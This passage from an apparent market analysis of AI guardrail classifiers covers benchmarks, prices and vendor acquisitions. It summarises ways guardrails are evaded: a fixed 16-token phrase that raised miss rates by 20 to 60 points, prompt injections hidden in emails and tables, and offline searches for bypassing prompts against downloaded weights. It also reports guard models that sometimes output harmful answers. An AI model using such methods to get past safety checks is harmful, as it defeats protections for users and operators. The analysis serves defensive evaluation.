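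One explanation is that Qwen3Guard's training data included the public prompts or others like them. Young considers this likely but unproven, since the new prompts may just be harder. Young also chose attack styles that seemed likely to succeed. The sample is small, but its margin of error of about eight points can't explain a fall of nearly 60. A buyer choosing by public score would have picked Qwen3Guard, which lost the most on new prompts.

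Young also found that two of the models sometimes answered a prompt instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's model did this in 13.6% of its responses, writing long answers that sometimes included the harmful content it was supposed to block. Granite Guardian 3.2 did the same in 11.1% of cases. An application that only reads verdicts wouldn't show these answers to anyone, but its developer would have to decide how to handle messages that get no verdict.

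A change of format can reduce a guardrail's accuracy as much as a change of wording. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails on ATBench, a collection of records of what AI agents did over many steps. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 7.3 out of 100, and two sizes of Qwen3Guard had 8.3 and 9.8. With scores this low, either they missed nearly all the unsafe records or almost everything they flagged was harmless. The smaller Qwen3Guard had scored between 66 and 86 on ordinary prompts and replies. Two paid general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, scored 61.9 and 66.5 on ATBench.

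The researchers then gave the smaller Qwen3Guard, which has only 0.6 billion parameters, extra training. They used 1,000 existing safety cases, each rewritten in several formats, such as a conversation and an agent's log. The model's F1 on ATBench rose to 66.4, level with GPT-5.2, and its scores on ordinary prompts hardly changed. A free model and a modest dataset were enough to fix a serious weakness. This is encouraging for a start-up, but rivals can do the same, so it may struggle to charge for the fix for many years.

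### Tests on agents

Llama Guard 3 worked well on tool calls but poorly on prompt injections. In Ray's set of 60 tool calls, it flagged 85% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the harmless calls. On the AgentDojo instructions, it flagged 19 of the 35 injections (54%) and wrongly blocked 10% of the ordinary tasks. With so few injections, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 70%. Llama Guard has no category for prompt injection, so the result is mainly a warning against assuming that a content classifier protects an agent.

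In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai tested ten free tools that do claim to detect injections. It used 11,250 attacks hidden in emails and 22,550 hidden in tables, with the same 11,248 harmless prompts in both tests. PIGuard, the best overall, caught 96% of the email attacks and 94% of the table attacks. Judging by its precision, it also flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts, which would make it unusable for most businesses without further tuning. Sentinel had the best balance between catching email attacks (82%) and wrongly flagging harmless prompts (about 6%), but it caught only 2% of the table attacks. The second version of a detector from Protect AI, a security company, caught 58% of the email attacks and 4% of the table attacks.

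The harmless prompts in this test came from a collection of chat messages, not from emails or tables. A detector could therefore have scored well or badly because it responded to the format, and in either case its score would not predict how it handles a real inbox full of harmless email.

Mozilla.ai also asked two free general-purpose judges to spot faulty calls to outside tools, such as calls with missing details. At first, one judge had an F1 of 0.38 and the other 0.09, on a scale from 0 to 1. Worked examples raised the second judge's F1 to 0.50, but it often contradicted itself when it judged the same calls again. Neither judge was built for this task, and Mozilla.ai mentions the latest Granite Guardian as a sign of progress.

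Only a test on a running agent can measure how a guardrail affects the agent's work. Ray ran a small agent through 949 tasks containing injected instructions, first without a guardrail and then with a 3-billion-parameter general model that checked each action. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, but the guardrail blocked 78% of the actions the agent attempted, and the share of tasks it finished fell from 25% to 18%. A more lenient guardrail blocked 12% of actions and hardly affected the agent's work, but 30 attacks still succeeded. Few businesses would accept either result, which suggests that there is still plenty of room for a better product, free or paid.

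Rewording can also weaken detection. When Ray added one fixed 16-token phrase to the malicious instructions, the miss rates of 8 of 11 models rose significantly, by 20 to 60 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no increase.

### Do open weights help attackers or defenders?

These tests didn't include attackers who study a guardrail's weights and design prompts against it. Such attackers worry David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, who told Nolan that releasing classifiers such as gpt-oss-safeguard "can help attackers as well as defenders". Software can try hundreds of thousands of prompts on a downloaded copy, and the prompts that succeed sometimes also work on closed models, so the release may also harm people who don't use the free guardrail.

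Private attempts matter because they let an attacker try many more prompts. Suppose one in 10,000 automatically generated prompts gets past a guardrail. If a hosted service bans an account after 50 attempts, an attacker has about a 0.5% chance of success per account. An attacker who has the weights can make 100,000 attempts without anyone noticing and is almost certain to find at least one prompt that gets past the guardrail. The attacker still has to know which guardrail a company uses, and the prompt has to work on the model behind it.

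Vasilios Mavroudis accepts that sharing defences may cause "short-term pain" but expects it to make them robust in the long term, because researchers everywhere can find and fix weaknesses. He also thinks OpenAI probably sees little risk to its own products, which have other safeguards.

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that determined attackers will succeed anyway, so it is useful to give developers something that stops the less determined ones. His group had recently found, by chance, a method that bypassed the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time.

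Mavroudis's argument depends on someone using the research to make a new version of the model. Meta last updated Prompt Guard in April 2025, so attackers have had more than a year and a half to study the current version, and its users have borne the harm without much of the benefit. A hosted vendor can change its classifier on the day it learns of an attack, though customers have to trust that it does.

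Trager's 95% figure is good evidence that keeping weights secret offers little protection, since major developers don't publish most of their safeguards. But the figure describes what experts can do. If an expert uses open weights to find a prompt that works and then posts it online, people with no skill or determination can copy it. The argument is also stronger for chatbots than for agents. Most people who misuse a shop's chatbot are bored or curious, and a free guardrail will stop many of them. Someone who plants instructions for an agent that can make payments has a financial reason to keep trying.

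For a chatbot with little at stake, Trager seems right that a free guardrail does more good than harm. Krueger's concern is more serious for agents, and vendors that train their own models and keep them private can use it as a selling point. A vendor that builds on free weights can't do the same unless it has changed them enough that attacks on the original model no longer work.

### What test scores leave out of a price

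One guardrail can be much more useful to a customer than another with the same F1 score. Suppose one has a recall of 84% and a false positive rate of 5%, and another has 81% and 1%. On a test in which half the items are harmful, both have an F1 of 89%. At the company with a million messages, the second would miss 30 more harmful messages but raise 39,960 fewer false alarms. A company that pays people to review flagged messages would want the second, but a suicide-prevention service might well want the first because it misses fewer harmful messages.

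Benchmarks also compare guardrails before any customization, while companies use them after weeks of adjustment. A free model with a mediocre score might do very well once a bank has written its own policy and tested it on its customers' messages. A paid product might improve as much, perhaps with the vendor doing the work. A trial on the bank's own traffic would show which works better for the bank, but companies seldom publish such trials.

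Classification tests don't cover the logs, contracts and support that vendors sell with the classifier. A hospital may pay for a product because the vendor will sign an agreement about patient data, even if the product scores slightly worse than a free model on every benchmark.

A free model can push down the price of a better paid model through the investment squeeze that Farrell and Katz describe. If the vendor's contract forbids the tests that would prove its product better, a customer can bargain using public benchmark scores, even scores that would drop sharply on unfamiliar prompts.

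## Prices and use of guardrails in deployed products

A customer who bargains with a vendor over benchmark scores will have more leverage if other companies already rely on the free model. Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other companies' sites, is the clearest example. Its AI Gateway service passes messages between an application and the language models it uses. Liao's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* describes how Cloudflare added guardrails to this service by running Meta's Llama Guard 3 on its own GPUs.

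### Free models inside paid products

Cloudflare's customers turn on the guardrails on a settings page and choose whether to check prompts, replies or both, and whether the gateway should ignore, flag or block each category of harm. In Liao's example, a user asks an OpenAI model how to steal company data without anyone noticing. The gateway first sends the question to Llama Guard, which returns the code for non-violent crimes, and the gateway blocks the message. OpenAI never receives it, so the customer pays only Cloudflare, for the computing that Llama Guard uses.

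Cloudflare built the settings page, the logs and the connections to many companies' models, which are much of what a guardrail vendor sells, and got the classifier, Llama Guard, free from Meta. The settings page uses Llama Guard's categories, so Meta's list of harms also reached businesses that had never downloaded the model. But Meta earns no fee from this, and Cloudflare could easily replace Llama Guard. Liao wrote that Cloudflare planned to add other models, let customers define their own categories, and protect against prompt injection, which Llama Guard doesn't cover.

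Other companies sell access to free guardrail models without building a product around them. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price list from August 2026 lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard at a per-token price, alongside Amazon's own guardrails. Microsoft hosts Llama Guard 3 while selling a competing service, according to LLM Reference, a site that compares model hosts. Mozilla.ai's *Guardrails* catalogue includes a hosted moderation service that runs IBM's Granite Guardian. These listings are weaker evidence of use than Cloudflare's product, because a cloud provider can offer hundreds of models that hardly anyone uses.

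Public examples probably understate how many products contain free models. A vendor has little reason to advertise that its classifier is based on a free model, and the Apache licence doesn't require it to say so in its marketing.

### Paid services inside free toolkits

Paid guardrails also reach customers through free software. In March 2025 Palo Alto Networks announced that developers could call its paid service, AI Runtime Security API Intercept, from NVIDIA's free toolkit, NeMo Guardrails. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Securing GenAI with AI Runtime Security and NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails* (2025), the toolkit first checks the user's message and blocks it if it matches one of the developer's rules. Otherwise the paid service checks the message for prompt injection, malicious links and leaks of sensitive data, then allows or blocks it.

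Palo Alto Networks charges for each call to the service, according to its AWS Marketplace listing, so if the free toolkit stops 5% of messages, the company loses the fees on that 5%. In return, it can sell to developers who have already chosen NVIDIA's toolkit, and it doesn't have to build the part that controls the dialogue. NVIDIA's willingness to connect a paid service fits the investment squeeze that Farrell and Katz describe, but NVIDIA may simply want its toolkit to work with more products because that makes it more useful.

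Customers can also use Lakera Guard through APISIX, an open-source gateway with a plugin that sends messages to Lakera and acts on the verdict. According to Apache APISIX's *ai-lakera-guard* documentation, the customer sets the detectors and thresholds in Lakera's system rather than in the gateway. A customer who left Lakera could keep the gateway but would have to rebuild those settings elsewhere.

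Some customers may even pay for two guardrails. AWS promotes a product from TrendAI that filters prompts and replies alongside Amazon's own guardrails.

### One interface for many guardrails

Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail is free code that lets a developer call many different guardrails in the same way. Its catalogue has 40 entries, eight of which are hosted services. The rest are mostly open classifiers and language models acting as judges. A developer can replace one guardrail with another by changing a few lines of code.

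A common interface reduces a vendor's pricing power by making it cheaper for customers to leave. Suppose a paid guardrail is no better than its rival, but switching would take 160 hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, or $16,000. A customer who looks two years ahead will pay up to about $667 a month more than the rival charges before switching. If the common interface saves 60 of those hours, that limit falls to about $417 a month.

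The other 100 hours in this example are for work that any-guardrail can't eliminate, such as retesting thresholds, rewriting the policy and getting legal approval for a new contract. The guardrails' verdicts also aren't fully interchangeable. Amazon's service, for example, returns an action instead of a probability.

The interface may matter more before a customer buys a guardrail. A bank could run five guardrails on the same week of messages and use the results to negotiate with vendors, which would help it more than citing a public benchmark. This would affect prices only if enough customers did it, and the tool's existence is not evidence that they do.

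### Download counts

CloudPrice, another price-tracking site, recorded 131,512 downloads of Llama Guard 3 8B from Hugging Face over 30 days in mid-2026, and 4,949,411 since its release. These numbers show interest in the model but are a poor measure of its use. Cloudflare may have needed only one download to serve all its customers, while a start-up whose automated tests download the model 50 times a day would add 1,500 downloads a month even if it never used the model in a product.

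The model has averaged roughly 200,000 downloads a month since Meta released it in July 2024, well above the recent figure. This trend is just as hard to interpret, because people may have stopped using the model, moved to Llama Guard 4, or kept the copies they had.

### What cloud providers charge

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced lower prices for two kinds of check from December 1. Content filters, which look for harmful material, became 80% cheaper, and denied topics, which block subjects that the customer describes, became 85% cheaper. Both now cost $0.15 per 1,000 text units, where a unit is up to 1,000 characters. The percentages imply earlier prices of $0.75 for content filters and $1.00 for denied topics.

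In June 2025 Amazon introduced a Standard tier for Bedrock Guardrails that handles typing errors better and supports up to 60 languages, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025). In August 2026 the Standard tier cost the same $0.15 as the older one.

By then Amazon also sold some checks separately, at $0.07 per 1,000 units for harmful content and $0.08 for prompt attacks. A customer who needs only the harmful content check can pay about half the usual price. Free models cover harmful content much better than prompt injection, so competition from them should have lowered the price of the harmful content check more, but it is only one cent per 1,000 units cheaper than the prompt attack check.

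European customers can pay much more. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* page for its separate European service listed the older content filter at about €0.26 per 1,000 units in July 2026. That is at least 72% above the main price, assuming a euro is worth at least a dollar. Higher computing costs may explain part of the gap, though AWS charged only 25% more in Frankfurt than in the United States for machines to run a customer's own model.

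Microsoft's prices have also fallen. Zarfati (2023), in *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety*, gave a launch price of $0.75 per 1,000 text records, more than six months before Meta released the first Llama Guard. A record is up to 1,000 characters (Microsoft, *Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane* pricing page), so this matched Amazon's price before the cut. By August 2026 Microsoft charged $0.38, according to Turbo360, an Azure cost-management company. The rate covers prompt attacks as well as harmful content.

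Google charges much less than either. Google Cloud's *Model Armor* page lists the first two million tokens a month as free and each further million at $0.10. The service covers prompt injection, sensitive data and malicious files as well as harmful content. Google also includes it in Gemini Enterprise subscriptions and gives Security Command Center subscribers three billion tokens a month.

OpenAI's moderation service is free for its API customers (*Is the Moderation endpoint free to use?*). OpenAI kept it free when it introduced a more accurate version in September 2024 (*Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*). The main restriction is volume. Customers on the lowest tier can make 5,000 requests a day, or about 150,000 a month. OpenAI raises the limits automatically for customers who spend more on its API, which is how a company would treat a complement to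 its paid models.

The table compares earlier and later prices where both are public.

| Product | Unit | Earlier price | Price in August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon content filters | 1,000 text units | $0.75, before December 2024 | $0.15 | −80% |
| Amazon denied topics | 1,000 text units | $1.00, before December 2024 | $0.15 | −85% |
| Microsoft text checks | 1,000 text records | $0.75, May 2023 | $0.38 | −49% |
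| Microsoft image checks | 1,000 images | $1.50, May 2023 | $0.75 | −50% |
| Llama Guard 3 on Cloudflare | 1 million input tokens | $0.48, April 2025 | $0.484 | about 0% |

### What hosts charge for free models

The cost of using a free model doesn't necessarily fall either. Cloudflare's *llama-guard-3-8b* page lists almost the same price as in April 2025 (last row).

Hosts charge very different prices for Llama Guard 3, even though the weights are identical. LLM Reference lists $0.20 per million input tokens at Fireworks AI, $0.30 at Replicate, $0.37 at Microsoft and $0.48 at Cloudflare. TokenCalc lists $0.055 at DeepInfra in April 2026, about a ninth of Cloudflare's price. These gaps suggest that customers don't treat the hosts as interchangeable. For example, a company that already uses Cloudflare may not think it worth adding another supplier to save a few hundred dollars.

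If a host drops Llama Guard 4, customers can move to another. The chip company Groq used to offer the model for $0.20 per million tokens, but LLM Gateway, which routes requests to different hosts, lists Groq's version as deactivated since March 29, 2026. In October, other hosts still offered the same weights, some for $0.18.

### What independent vendors charge

Independent vendors publish fewer prices, and those they publish are high. AWS Marketplace's *Check Point AI Defense Plane* listing offers ten million guardrail requests a year for $74,000, or $7.40 per 1,000. The underlying product is the former Lakera Guard, which Check Point acquired in 2025, according to eesel AI's *A complete guide to Lakera pricing in 2026*. SafePrompt, a much smaller vendor, charges $29 a month for 10,000 requests, or $2.90 per 1,000. It advertises its public prices as an advantage over rivals that make customers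 ask for a quote.

Lakera has a free plan with up to 10,000 requests a month and a business plan that customers have to negotiate. In October 2026, CostBench's *All Lakera Guard Plans & Pricing* listed no price for the business plan, only an instruction to contact the sales team.

Several products in AWS Marketplace's *Protect AI The Platform for AI and ML Security* entry are listed at $1.00 for twelve months, which is evidently a placeholder. Vendors also measure use in different ways. The smallest plan in AWS Marketplace's *Wallarm AI Hypervisor* listing allows up to two billion requests a month but also limits how many processors a customer can monitor, so a buyer couldn't easily compare it with Check Point's price per request.

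### The cost of 100 million checks

A company that makes 100 million checks a month, each on 500 tokens of English text, would process 50 billion tokens. Running Llama Guard 4 on DeepInfra at $0.18 per million tokens, it would pay $9,000 a month for that text. The few tokens that the model generates for each verdict add little. The instructions and list of harms in the prompt add more, because the host charges for them on every check. If they take up 200 tokens, the bill rises to $12,600.

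Amazon and Microsoft charge for text in units of up to 1,000 characters. English averages about four characters per token, so each message is about 2,000 characters, or two units. At $0.15 per 1,000 units, Amazon's content filters cost $30,000 a month. If every message ran slightly over 2,000 characters, each would count as three units and the bill would be $45,000. Very short messages also cost more per character, because even a one-word reply counts as a whole unit.

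To host the model itself, the company needs machines and staff. AWS rents capacity for a customer's own model at $0.05718 per unit per minute, and a model based on Llama 3.1 8B, such as Llama Guard 3, needs two of these units. One copy running for a 30-day month therefore costs about $4,940. If $n$ is the number of copies and $s$ is the number of full-time engineers, each costing $200,000 a year, the monthly cost in dollars is

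$$C = 4{,}940\,n + 16{,}667\,s$$

Fifty billion tokens a month is an average of about 19,300 tokens a second. If peak traffic is twice that and each copy of the model can process 10,000 tokens a second, the company needs four copies, which cost about $19,800 if they run all month. Half an engineer's time brings the total to about $28,100. The total would be $18,200 if each copy were twice as fast, and $47,900 if each were half as fast. Self-hosting could therefore be much cheaper or much more expensive than Amazon's filters, depending on how efficiently the company runs the model. AWS can shut down idle copies, so a company with long quiet periods would pay less.

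| Option | Assumption | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 on DeepInfra | $0.055 per million tokens | $2,750 |
| Google Model Armor | $0.10 per million tokens | $5,000 |
| Llama Guard 4 on DeepInfra | $0.18 per million tokens | $9,000 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B on AWS | 500-token policy, 200 tokens of output | $11,000 |
| Llama Guard 3 on Cloudflare | $0.484 per million input tokens | $24,200 |
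| Self-hosted Llama Guard 3 | four copies and half an engineer | $28,100 |
| Amazon content filters | two text units per check | $30,000 |
| Microsoft text checks | two text records per check | $76,000 |
| Check Point guardrails | list price with no volume discount | $740,000 |

Only the self-hosted row includes staff costs, although a guardrail hosted by another company also needs someone to tune and test it. The Llama Guard rows leave out the prompt's instructions, and none of the rows adjusts for accuracy. A company making 1.2 billion requests a year would ask Check Point for a private offer instead of paying the full list price, but Check Point would have to take about 96% off that price to match Amazon.

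The result depends mostly on which paid product the company would otherwise buy. Suppose a hosted copy of Llama Guard 4 needs half an engineer's time beyond what a paid service would need, or $8,333 a month. The free model starts to save money when the number of checks a month exceeds

$$N = \frac{8{,}333}{p_{\text{paid}} - p_{\text{free}}}$$

where $p_{\text{paid}}$ and $p_{\text{free}}$ are the prices of one check. Llama Guard 4 costs $0.00009 per check and Amazon's filters cost $0.0003, so the company breaks even at about 40 million checks a month. Against Check Point's list price of $0.0074, it would need only about 1.1 million. Google's service costs $0.00005 per check, less than the hosted free model, so there is no volume at which switching to Llama Guard 4 on DeepInfra would save money.

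Staff time matters most for small customers. At one million checks a month, Llama Guard 4 costs $90 and Amazon's filters cost $300. The $210 saving would pay for about two hours of an engineer's time, which would cover little of the work of testing a new guardrail. Free models are therefore a more credible alternative for very large customers, or for anyone who would otherwise pay an independent vendor's list price.

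### How far prices support commoditization

Basic classification has become cheap. Again assuming four characters per token, Microsoft's launch price was equivalent to about $3 per million tokens, while Amazon now charges $0.60 and Google $0.10. Check Point's list price is equivalent to $14.80, but its product includes a management system around the classifier. These prices fit the prediction that commoditization lowers the price of the classifier while the rest of the product holds its value. However, there are no comparable earlier prices for Lakera or Check Point, so it isn't clear whether their products held their value. It also isn't clear what large customers pay.

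Microsoft charges about 2.5 times as much for guardrails as Amazon and 15 times as much as Google. These differences are too large for a true commodity. The products aren't identical, and some businesses probably use whichever guardrail comes with the cloud they already have, perhaps without comparing prices.

Free competition may have contributed to Amazon's price cut, which came a year after Meta released Llama Guard and about two months after OpenAI launched its improved free moderation model. But the details don't suggest that free guardrail models were the main cause. Amazon made its deepest cut to denied topics, which need a classifier that can apply the customer's own description. Llama Guard's categories were editable, but free models built mainly to apply customers' descriptions didn't arrive until late 2025. Amazon didn't lower its $0.15 price again after they arrived, though it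 improved the filters and offered a cheaper separate check.

Amazon's other prices are also hard to explain by competition from free models. Amazon charges $0.17 per 1,000 text units for each policy in its Automated Reasoning checks, which use formal logic to test whether an answer follows a set of rules. None of the main free guardrail models does this. If free alternatives were the main reason prices are low, this check should cost much more than the content filters, but it costs only two cents more.

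Microsoft cut its text and image prices by about half, even though free guardrails were much scarcer for images than for text. Cheaper computing could explain both cuts, as could a decision to reprice the whole service, perhaps in response to other cloud providers. Microsoft and Amazon now both charge $0.75 per 1,000 images, which suggests that at least one of them considered the other's price.

Cloud providers also had their own reasons to make guardrails cheap. Microsoft was already using its content-safety models in Azure OpenAI in May 2023, before Llama Guard existed. Like OpenAI and Google, it could earn money from the language models and treat the guardrail as part of the service. Free weights make it harder for these companies to raise prices, since large customers could switch to hosting their own guardrails. But an independent vendor would have to compete with Google's $0.10 price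 even without free guardrail models.

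## What happened to guardrail firms and projects

Many independent guardrail vendors were sold between 2024 and 2026, mostly to large security companies and usually for more than $100 million. New vendors also kept appearing. These facts suggest that free guardrail models and cheap cloud filters did not badly hurt independent vendors, since otherwise some should have closed or sold for very little. The best-documented casualty is LLM Guard, which was itself free.

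### The acquisitions

The research firm Forrester counted eight large vendors that had spent more than $2 billion in 18 months on start-ups that secure companies' use of AI, in *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*. Some of its prices were estimates, and at least two seem to have been too high: about $250 million for Prompt Security and about $300 million for Lakera. Both matched press reports at the time. SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne acquires AI security startup Prompt Security* (2025) cited a range of $250 million to $300 million, and CTech published its estimate for Lakera in *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security*.

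The buyers of Prompt Security and Lakera later reported lower prices than the press had. In a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, SentinelOne (2025) reported paying about $180 million in cash and shares for Prompt Security. Check Point reported paying about $190 million for Lakera, after subtracting the cash Lakera held. Press figures sometimes include bonuses for staff who stay, which may explain part of the gap. For Protect AI, Forrester gives a price of $650 million and CRN's *10 Hot AI Security Startups To Know In 2025* (2025) gives $700 million.

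| Firm | Buyer | Announced | Price | Source of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | August 2024 | about $500 million | Forrester, an estimate |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | April 2025 | $650–700 million | Forrester, CRN |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | August 2025 | about $180 million | SentinelOne |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | September 2025 | $180 million | Forrester |
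| Pangea | CrowdStrike | September 2025 | $260 million | Forrester |
| Lakera | Check Point | September 2025 | about $190 million, net of cash | Check Point |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | March 2026 | undisclosed | |

The eight deals Forrester lists also include Cato Networks' purchase of Aim Security for $300 million to $350 million and Tenable's purchase of Apex Security for about $105 million. Using the buyers' own figures for Prompt Security and Lakera, the eight deals total about $2.4 billion.

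These don't look like distress sales. According to SiliconANGLE, the press estimate for Prompt Security was more than ten times what the start-up had raised, so it must have raised less than $30 million. Even the lower price of $180 million was at least six times the amount raised. A high price doesn't prove that the start-up was doing well on its own, though, because a buyer pays for what it expects to earn with the product.

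Several of these firms sold products that do things Llama Guard doesn't. SiliconANGLE describes Prompt Security's product as protecting workers from risky AI applications. According to Forrester, Cisco wanted Robust Intelligence for testing models, and Promptfoo makes software for testing AI applications before release. Lakera and CalypsoAI had products closer to the free models, and they were acquired for much less than Protect AI or Robust Intelligence. Competition from free models could explain the lower prices, but so could having fewer customers, and it is hard to tell without revenue figures.

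### How many vendors there are

Prompt Security's *AI Security Startups Map* (2025), a continuously updated directory, listed 457 vendors on October 14, 2026, and labeled 233 of them "Runtime & Guardrails". The totals later rose to 466 and 237.

Prompt Security's *About this Map & Methodology* explains that a vendor qualifies if it has publicly described a product whose main purpose is to secure AI agents, models or workflows. The directory includes the AI security lines of larger companies, and it keeps acquired firms because their products are still on the market. A vendor can have several labels, and the October figures average about 2.7 labels per vendor. Almost a third of the vendors (143) are older security companies that moved into AI.

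The total of 233 counts large and tiny firms equally. According to Prompt Security, AariaSec, founded in 2025, is funded by its founders and has three pilot customers but no revenue. ActiveFence has raised $140 million, and its clients include NVIDIA, Amazon and TikTok.

The directory has also grown faster than the market. It gained 163 vendors in about four months, reaching 294 in June 2026. The number founded between 2023 and 2025 rose from 177 to 262, so at least 85 of the vendors Prompt Security added had already existed for months or years. The directory's total for disclosed funding nearly doubled over the same period, from $7.5 billion to $14.5 billion, for much the same reason, and that total includes money that older companies raised for other products.

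Founding dates are better evidence of entry. The October list has 109 vendors founded in 2025, more than in any other year. Their founders could already download Llama Guard and knew that cloud providers sold cheap filters. They and their investors evidently still saw an opportunity. However, not all of these vendors sell guardrails, and some founders may have started a company because free weights made it cheaper. The directory doesn't list which vendors build on free models, so we can't use it to separate the two effects predicted by theory, lost customers and lower costs.

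The directory is also a poor guide to failures. A firm that closes without finding a buyer has no product to list, so it can disappear from the directory without being recorded as an exit. Prompt Security, which now belongs to SentinelOne and sells guardrails itself, has no particular reason to look for competitors that have closed. The directory is therefore good evidence that firms kept entering the market, but weak evidence of how many vendors gave up or how many more would have started without free guardrails.

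### What vendors sell now

The largest category in the directory is "Observability & Governance", rather than guardrails, with 298 vendors. These products find the AI agents a company is running, record what they do and enforce policies on them. A security team might use one to discover that the marketing department has connected an agent to the customer database, and later to show an auditor which records the agent opened. A free classifier can't do this, because it processes one message at a time and has no information about what else the company has installed.

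Prompt Security's definition of the guardrails category has also moved away from what the free models do best. It covers prompt injection, jailbreaks, data theft and unauthorized tool calls, but doesn't mention harmful content. One would expect this if free models and cheap filters had taken over the market for detecting harmful text. It could also reflect the directory's readers, who mostly work in security and may not consider hate speech their responsibility.

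Some vendors instead entered the growing guardrail market when free models were already available. ActiveFence, founded in 2018, has long detected hate, fraud and disinformation for online platforms. It now also sells guardrails and testing for AI models, and is changing its name to Alice. AGAT Software, founded in 2006, had spent a decade making tools that check business communications for compliance before it added a firewall for employees' use of chatbots.

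The security company Proofpoint bought Acuvity in February 2026. Acuvity's product controlled which AI services employees could use, removed sensitive data from prompts, monitored what agents did and kept an audit trail. CRN's *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026) lists firms with a similar range, from agent security and governance to runtime protection and red-teaming.

Unlike classifiers, permission controls don't have to recognize an attack. Aggrete, a start-up from 2026, makes software that checks each call an agent makes to an outside tool against fixed rules. One rule can stop an agent from sending anything out after it has read untrusted content. If a stranger's email tells an agent to forward invoices and Prompt Guard misses it, Aggrete's rule would still block the forwarding because the email came from outside the company. But the rule would also block the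 agent from forwarding a customer's email to the right department, which is what many companies want an email agent for.

Free guardrails now come from vendors as well as from AI developers. Aggrete's software is open source, and so is part of Acuvity's. A vendor that releases a free basic version hopes that some users will later pay for hosting, support or extra functions.

Vendors that discuss free tools in public tend to accept the free classifiers themselves and argue about the work needed to use them. One example is *LLM Guard Is Archived*, which Ben wrote for Grepture, a company that sells a gateway with built-in checks. Ben argues that customers who run free components have to host the models, tune the thresholds and keep up with several projects' updates. A library also protects only the parts of an application where a programmer remembered to call it, whereas a gateway checks all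 the traffic that passes through it. Grepture also keeps an audit trail and has published the core of its gateway as open source.

The coverage argument is good, particularly for agents that make calls no programmer wrote by hand. The speed comparison is less fair. Ben gives 100 milliseconds to 5 seconds for each of LLM Guard's model-based checks and single-digit milliseconds for a gateway, but the gateway figure is for simple pattern matching. A gateway that runs a language model on every message will also be slow.

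### Why the firms sold

A guardrail vendor can have good reason to sell itself even if its business is healthy. Suppose a start-up has 50 customers that each pay $100,000 a year for its guardrail, or $5 million in total. A large security company has 5,000 customers. If it adds the guardrail to its platform at half the price and 5% of its customers buy it, it earns $12.5 million a year. That is two and a half times what the start-up earns from the product, so the two companies can agree on a sale price that suits both.

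Now suppose a free model forces both companies to halve their prices. The start-up's revenue falls to $2.5 million and the large company's to $6.25 million, but the ratio stays the same, so they still have a reason to make the deal. Competition from the free model would lower the start-up's sale price, not prevent the sale. The number of acquisitions is therefore weak evidence that free models are squeezing guardrail firms, and nobody knows what Lakera would have sold for without Prompt Guard.

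The parties' own explanations fit this example fairly well. In SentinelOne's announcement, Prompt Security looked forward to using the buyer's platform, sales channel and customer base. Check Point (2025) wanted to offer a complete set of AI security products. Forrester adds that buyers were short of specialists and time, and that none wanted to be "the only major player without an AI security story". Sellers faced tight security budgets and national rules that a small company struggles to meet in every country. Neither side would want to announce that free software had made the product less valuable, so their silence is weak evidence that it hadn't. Forrester had less reason to avoid the subject, and it doesn't mention free models either.

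Bundling was probably a greater threat than free models to the remaining independents. Forrester tells security managers that they won't have to combine separate products, because AI checks are coming to the platforms they already use, though it also advises them to ask whether the checks will cost extra. If the checks don't cost extra, the bundled guardrail is free too, but it comes with a console, support and a contract that the customer has already signed, so it competes with much more of what an independent vendor sells. Some acquisitions may also have led to others. Once Cisco and Palo Alto Networks had each bought a start-up, the remaining start-ups had fewer large buyers to approach. The directory lists 4 acquisitions for 2024, 13 for 2025 and 19 for 2026 up to mid-October, though not all of the firms sold guardrails.

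Customers wanted fewer suppliers across the security industry. Kroll's *Cybersecurity Software Sector Update* (2025) counted a record 234 cybersecurity deals in the first nine months of 2025, worth $63.3 billion. Palo Alto Networks bought the identity company CyberArk for $24.1 billion, about ten times the combined value of the eight AI deals Forrester covered. In November 2026 CrowdStrike agreed to buy the network security company Zscaler for $43.9 billion, according to Forrester's *Security Services*. No free guardrail model competes with CyberArk or Zscaler. Small guardrail vendors would probably have found buyers in these years regardless of what Meta released.

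Some of these firms also gained customers through free software. On September 5, 2025, NVIDIA connected its free toolkit, NeMo Guardrails, to Pangea's guardrail (NVIDIA, 2025). CrowdStrike announced the same month that it would buy Pangea.

Another possible reason for selling is that the main models were improving. If a chatbot refuses harmful requests and ignores injected instructions by itself, its owner has less need for a guardrail. Unit 42's test of cloud platforms somewhat supports this, because the filters on replies had little left to catch. But demand doesn't seem to have fallen. CTech's *SentinelOne’s $24.4 million restructuring charge hits profits as AI security ARR triples* reported that SentinelOne's recurring revenue from AI security had tripled, and that Prompt Security was one of the fastest-growing parts of that business. Some of the increase presumably came from SentinelOne's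 larger sales force, as Prompt Security had hoped.

### Doubts that guardrails work

Sander Schulhoff, who runs the prompt-hacking competition HackAPrompt, gave a harsher explanation for why founders might want to sell early. On Lenny's Podcast in December 2025, Schulhoff argued that guardrails don't work against a determined attacker. The number of possible prompts is practically unlimited, so a vendor's claim to stop 99% of attacks is little evidence that it can stop the ones it hasn't tried. Schulhoff expected a market correction once customers understood this.

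The first part of the argument is well supported. In Ray's experiments, for example, one fixed phrase greatly raised the miss rates of most models tested. But this part applies to free guardrails as much as to paid ones, and a guardrail that stops only less determined people can still be useful, as Trager argues.

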